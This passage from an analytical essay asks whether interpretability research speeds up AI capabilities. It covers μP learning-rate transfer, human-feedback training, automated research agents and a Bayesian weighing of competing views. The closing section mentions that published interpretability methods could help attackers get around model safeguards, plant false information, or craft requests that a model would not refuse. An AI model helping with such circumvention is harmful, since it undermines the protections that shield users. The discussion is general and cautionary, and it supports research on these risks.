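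Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The concept module accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes loss appear to improve faster with scale. The researchers acknowledge this distortion, which resembles the one that misled Kaplan and colleagues. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but this comparison does not isolate the module's effect.

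The results also apply only to models with this module. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared units in nine image models using more than 130,000 human responses. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to interpret, and none of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. These findings are compatible with Guide Labs' results, because Guide Labs trains its models to be interpretable and the developers of the image models did not.

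If laws of this kind prove reliable, interpretability could become as quantitative and easy to apply as scaling laws without showing developers how to lower the loss. That would support the structural view and weaken the idea that interpretability offers little guidance on design choices.

### What automated research changes

AI agents can now test many small changes to a model with little human help. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra code that trains a language model with 50 million parameters. The agents changed the code, trained each version for up to ten minutes on one GPU and used the result to decide what to try next. A search could include 100 experiments, or about 17 GPU-hours of training, roughly an eighth of what it took to train the cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B.

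The agents had nine goals, such as using fewer parameters, less training data or less memory, while keeping prediction quality above a threshold. The smallest model that met the threshold had 13 million parameters. Chen and colleagues then used the collected discoveries in a new search for better predictions and trained the resulting model for an hour. With equal computation, its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program. This is a capability gain in a very small model, and many such gains shrink or disappear at larger scales.

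Automating experiments makes a described mechanism easier to exploit. After the paper on induction heads, a few specialists spent months designing layers that could do what induction heads do. An agent could read the same paper and test dozens of versions in a day. But agents that try so many changes may also find a useful layer without the paper, which would shorten the head start the paper gives. The agents in Auto-Research Arena arrived at several ideas that human researchers were already pursuing, including transformers that reuse the same layer several times. Automation could therefore allow more interpretability findings to lead to gains, while reducing the time each finding saves.

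Published findings may help most when agents use them to decide what to test. In one search, an agent reduced the memory a model needs for each request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1, and the model still met the quality threshold. One kibibyte holds only 512 numbers at 16 bits each, so the model can recall little of a long text. Average loss in a small model evidently did not penalise poor recall enough. An agent that knew why recall matters could add a recall test and reject the design before anyone paid to train a larger version.

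*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) offers weak evidence that access to published work helps a research agent. Over ten weeks, one agent designed an image model by running about a hundred experiments, which used some 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea produced roughly 80% of the gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The agent then made little progress for dozens of experiments, and recovered after the researchers gave it access to the literature. But they also changed other things at the same time, so the literature may not have caused the recovery. The final design did well on small benchmarks but fell short of the best models on ImageNet, a much larger one.

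Agents can also do some of the human work of interpretability, though not yet as well as experts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) asked agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as the Portuguese language. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while expert-chosen features scored 85.6. Agents were almost as good as experts at finding features that responded only to the right concept, but their features were much worse for steering, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. In *Pando* (2026), a research agent tried 78 ways to improve an interpretability agent, for about $600. The gains were small and mostly within the margin of error.

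These experiments test whether agents can do interpretability, not whether interpretability helps them build better models. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest positive result. It developed statistical models that an AI agent can understand by reading a text description, and data-analysis agents that used them improved their scores on one benchmark by up to 73%. But these were simple models of tabular data, which are much easier to describe than the inside of a language model. A more direct test would give half the agents in a benchmark like Auto-Research Arena probes and sparse autoencoders, count the use of those tools against their budgets, and compare the models they build with those of agents that see only the loss.

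## How far one precedent can predict another field

Until someone runs a test like that, forecasts of interpretability's spillover have to rely on comparisons with other research, usually scaling laws. The scaling laws case shows that research aimed at understanding AI can speed up its development, but one case isn't enough to establish how often this happens or which differences between scaling laws and interpretability matter.

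### A precedent chosen for its effects

People remember scaling laws as a precedent because they changed how companies train models. Researchers have published many other explanations of how neural networks learn, and most of them probably never affected a large training run. If 50 lines of such research had produced two large spillovers, the rate of large spillovers would be 4%, but no one could estimate that rate by studying only the most famous case.

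Tensor Programs, a series of theoretical papers on very wide networks, shows how much a prediction depends on the precedent chosen. The fifth paper, *Tensor Programs V* (Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, 2022), gave developers a rule for setting learning rates, which the researchers presented as the theory's first major practical payoff. Someone who used an earlier paper as the precedent would have expected little spillover from this kind of theory.

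Selection also makes the structural view look stronger than it is. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as new activation functions and better optimisers, gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2, compared with 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule. Engineers adopted many of those changes to improve models. Interpretability could therefore produce less spillover than scaling laws and still add as much to capabilities as a lot of ordinary capabilities research does.

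A single comparison also can't separate the possible causes. Scaling laws describe loss, recommend a design choice and take little work to apply, and a typical circuit has none of these properties. Any of the three could explain the difference in spillover, but the OpenAI team behind the 2020 curves also had the money to train GPT-3 and wanted to, which could explain it too. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases that share some of these properties with scaling laws but not others.

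### What a rival would have had to find

Researchers at Bell Laboratories and Baidu had fitted similar curves before 2020, so the OpenAI team contributed less to later models than the full influence of scaling laws suggests. Interpretability researchers' contributions are likewise smaller than the influence of their field's findings suggests, but the size of the difference may not be the same.

A rival laboratory had to do much the same research to benefit from scaling laws, training models of many sizes and fitting a curve. Rivals can usually achieve the gains from interpretability in more ways, so the head start it gives may well be shorter. For example, a rival needed only a layer that was good at recall to get the benefit of induction heads, and it could find one without ever discovering an induction head.

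One reason to expect the opposite is that few groups do interpretability research, so a finding that one group misses may stay undiscovered for longer. But this lengthens the head start only if the improvement is hard to reach another way.

### A theory that set learning rates

*Hyperparameters* are settings that a team fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Trying dozens of learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and copy it to the large one. This often fails with the usual set-up. In one test in *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed about tenfold as the network's width (the number of activations in each layer) grew from 256 to 8,192.

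Each activation in a hidden layer is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only as the square root of the width. Training then changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up. If every input is 1 and every weight rises by 0.001, the sum rises by 0.256 in a layer of width 256 and by 4.096 in a layer of width 4,096. A learning rate that works for a narrow model can therefore make a wide one unstable.

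The remedy is *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP. It sets the learning rate and the initial weights separately for each kind of layer, so that every layer's activations change by about the same amount in each step whatever the width. For Adam, a common optimiser, these settings depend on the width n as follows:

| Part of the network | Variance of the initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
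| Embedding | Constant | Constant |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n |

In a transformer, the rule also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors, rather than by the usual square root of that dimension.

Suppose the best learning rate for a model of width 256 is 0.008. A model of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so its hidden layers should use 0.0005. The embedding keeps 0.008 because it looks up a stored list of numbers for each token instead of summing across the width.

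### The GPT-3 test

The researchers tried the rule on the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a model of about 40 million parameters, and searched for good settings on that. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. They then trained the large model with the transferred settings, and trained another with OpenAI's original settings for comparison:

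| Test | 6.7 billion, transferred settings | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, as OpenAI published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | Not available |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation. Across all the tests, the model with transferred settings performed about as well as the published model twice its size. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the compute-equivalent gain would be about 1.8 after accounting for the compute used in the search.

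The true gain from the rule may be smaller. By mistake, the comparison model used a different way of representing token positions in attention. The model with transferred settings also kept diverging until the researchers switched to more precise arithmetic, which the comparison model did not use. Either difference could account for some of the improvement. Smaller experiments give stronger evidence for the narrower claim that the settings transfer. Training diverged when the researchers copied settings from a small translation model without using μP, but settings copied with μP performed about the same as well-tuned ones.

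### A rule that outran its explanation

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that real training violates some assumptions of the theory behind μP, such as that there are few training steps compared with the network's width. They tested all 16 combinations of four differences between μP and a standard set-up in which every learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from the embedding's learning rate, and when they corrected only that setting, the standard set-up transferred about as well as μP did.

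An engineer could have found the correction without any theory by testing each layer's learning rate separately, so the theory's head start may have been modest. But *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that lowering every learning rate together would leave a wide model's embeddings almost untrained. The theory led researchers to the right setting four years before anyone isolated it as the one that mattered most. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths also came in 2026, and it covers only linear networks.

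Developers started using the rule before the proof appeared. *Train an LLM using Maximal Update Parameterization*, a guide from the AI chip company Cerebras, reports that settings from a model with 40 million parameters lowered the loss of models with up to 2.7 billion. The published code of xAI's Grok contains multipliers that suggest xAI used the same rule. The GPT-4 technical report lists the 2022 paper in its references but never cites it in the text, which is a weaker hint.

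The rule has limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that it helps mainly in the early stages of training unless developers also adjust *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings change with the length of the run. New architectures can also need new derivations. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to derive a version for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Developers can instead measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a curve, without using the theory, though that takes many more training runs.

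μP is useful evidence because its theory concerns activations, which interpretability also studies, and does not predict loss. It still told developers what to do. However, it describes how much activations change and is silent on what they represent, so it does not show that a circuit diagram could be turned into a rule of this kind.

### Human feedback

The language models of 2020 learned to predict text from the internet, and users wanted them to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the first of these objectives misaligned with the second. Their project came from OpenAI's alignment team, and its method had three steps:

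1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest version of InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, so it added less than 2% to the computation. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

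This training did not target the loss on internet text, and it lowered scores on several tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this drop an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Human feedback therefore clearly shows that research can change products without describing the training loss. However, it did give developers a different number to maximise, which most interpretability findings do not.

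### How soon others would have used human feedback

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, worked on human feedback at OpenAI and defends the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thinks others would certainly have developed the method eventually. He also expects the side effects of safety researchers' work to be a small part of total AI progress, because these researchers are a small share of those working on AI and mostly do not aim to speed it up. His "wild" guess is that his own work on human feedback and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

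A commenter disagreed, estimating that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and that human feedback deserved most of the credit. The commenter argued that Anthropic was the only other laboratory to set up such a system in the year and a half after GPT-3, and that it employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done this or something equally good anyway. He thought ChatGPT owed more to OpenAI's decisions to train it as a conversational assistant for ordinary users and to make it easy for many people to try. He also thought that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as human feedback.

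The InstructGPT results count somewhat against that last claim. Contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model trained only to imitate their answers. That is a clear preference, but it does not measure how many customers would have avoided the weaker product. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour seemed to show what happens without human feedback. That evidence is weak because it depends on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

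The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that range, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter expected a larger effect, partly because more of the new money would go directly into building advanced AI.

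Another objection was that if human feedback would have been developed anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. He answered that doing things sooner matters. The same reasoning applies to interpretability. If a short head start makes both the safety benefit and the capability gain smaller, absolute spillover falls but relative spillover stays about the same. The head starts on safety and capabilities may differ, though, because far more people are looking for capability gains.

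### Seven kinds of research compared

The table lists these two cases alongside scaling laws and the main examples from interpretability. "Objective" means a language model's pretraining loss.

| Research | Measures the objective? | Prescribes a choice? | Cheap to apply? | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Yes | Yes, model size and amount of data | Yes | GPT-3, Chinchilla and many later models |
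| Hyperparameter transfer | No | Yes, learning rates and initial weights | Yes, after a search on a small model | Cerebras models, with signs of it in Grok |
| Human feedback | No, it supplies a separate reward | Yes, what to reward | Mostly, but it needs human labels | InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
| Induction heads | Indirectly, through recall | Partly, as a test for new layers | Yes, once someone has designed the layer | Influenced H3 and Mamba, with a looser link to Kimi K3 |
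| Attention sinks | No | Yes, a gate or an extra term in attention | Yes | gpt-oss, Qwen and Kimi K3 |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Sometimes, such as which examples to add | Costly to train, cheaper to reuse | Qwen experiments, but no known frontier training run |
| Probes as rewards | No, they supply a separate reward | Yes, what to reward | Yes, once there are labels | Goodfire's experiment on a 12-billion-parameter model |

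Measuring the objective explains little of this pattern. Only scaling laws measure it directly, yet developers also adopted hyperparameter transfer, human feedback and remedies for attention sinks, all of which gave them something specific to do. Low cost probably helps, but most of the rows have it, so we can't tell from the table how much it matters. The structural view would be more convincing without its premise about loss and with more weight on its premise about design choices.

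A research result can tell developers which method to choose and still do little to improve capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between common ways of lowering the learning rate during training, so a rule for choosing among them would be precise and easy to apply but almost worthless. Research on using probes as rewards also gives developers a specific method, but nobody has confirmed its use in a frontier model, possibly only because the method is new.

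The entries also depend on hindsight. Attention sinks have a "yes" under prescription because engineers worked out a remedy. Before that, a careful observer might have written "no", because a sink was known only as an odd pattern in the attention weights. If other circuits contain prescriptions that nobody has worked out yet, the maturity view is right about those circuits. Seven cases, chosen because people already discuss them, are not enough to tell how many such circuits exist.

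### What the lack of a confirmed gain proves

Suppose someone considers the structural and maturity views equally likely. They want to know whether any leading developer has confirmed a large capability gain that it owes to interpretability and would not otherwise have had as soon. Kimi K3 and the remedies for attention sinks don't qualify, because nobody has established that interpretability brought them forward. These invented probabilities describe what each view might predict for a field that still explains little:

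| Evidence by the end of 2026 | If the structural view is right | If the maturity view is right |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed gain | 5% | 15% |
| No confirmed gain | 95% | 85% |

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities. With no confirmed gain, the ratio is 95 to 85, or 1.12 to 1, in favour of the structural view, which raises that view's probability from 50% to 53%. The change is small because this result was likely under both views.

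A confirmed gain would have a much larger effect. It would favour the maturity view by 15 to 5, raising that view's probability from 50% to 75%.

The lack of a gain will also become more informative if the field improves. Suppose researchers could explain most of what a large model does, and the chance of a confirmed gain under the maturity view was then 70%. If there was still no gain, the ratio would be 95 to 30, and the probability of the structural view would rise to 76%.

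The absence of a confirmed gain is weaker evidence if developers keep some gains secret. If they announced only half, the chance of a confirmed gain would fall to 2.5% on the structural view and 7.5% on the maturity view. Seeing no confirmed gain would then raise the probability of the structural view only to 51%. A confirmed gain would still favour the maturity view by three to one.

The kind of method a developer adopted would also matter. Using a probe as a reward is compatible with the structural view. If such an adoption had a 10% chance under that view and a 15% chance under the maturity view, the news would raise the probability of the maturity view only to 60%. It would be far more surprising if a developer adopted a new layer that engineers had derived from a detailed circuit and that kept a large gain in the biggest models. If that had a 1% chance under the structural view and an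 8% chance under the maturity view, it would raise the probability of the maturity view to 89%.

### Whether interpretability is one field

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper questioned whether mechanistic interpretability is the right category for this debate. He thinks it is too narrow because any basic research on machine learning can have dangerous uses. μP, for example, came from basic theory and had nothing to do with circuits. He also thinks the category is too broad, because different kinds of interpretability research probably have very different effects on safety and capabilities. He also remarked that human feedback was changing the world while people worried about interpretability.

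An average can mislead when a field is this mixed. Suppose nine kinds of interpretability research each have a 1% chance of producing a large capability gain, and a tenth kind has a 40% chance. The average is about 5%, which describes none of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one kind produces a large gain is about 45%.

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations. "Pragmatic" researchers use probes and steering to solve immediate problems, while "ambitious" ones want a complete causal account of a model. Others study how abilities form during training, try to predict and shape a model's future behaviour, train models to explain themselves, or automate the analysis. The comparison with other research suggests that pragmatic work is more likely to produce capability gains soon, because it often produces a score or an intervention that developers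 can use. Ambitious work is the main test of the maturity view, and Barez and colleagues expect its impact to take much longer.

Their survey also has a section on the risks of interpretability. It names four:

- False confidence, when researchers declare a model safe after examining only part of it.
- Failure in use, when a tool that worked in tests stops working without warning.
- Misuse, when an attacker uses published methods to get around safeguards or plant false information in a model.
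- Opportunity cost, when interpretability takes money and people from other safety work.

Faster capability progress is not on the list. This suggests that it is not a prominent worry among these researchers, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The survey is about whether understanding models makes them safer, and these researchers have reasons to think well of their own field. Some may also see more capable models as a benefit.

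Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research because of possible misuse, since openness lets others check results and find failures. But they advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when publishing them would do too much harm. Here they worry about attackers, who could use an account of how a model refuses dangerous requests to write requests it would not refuse.
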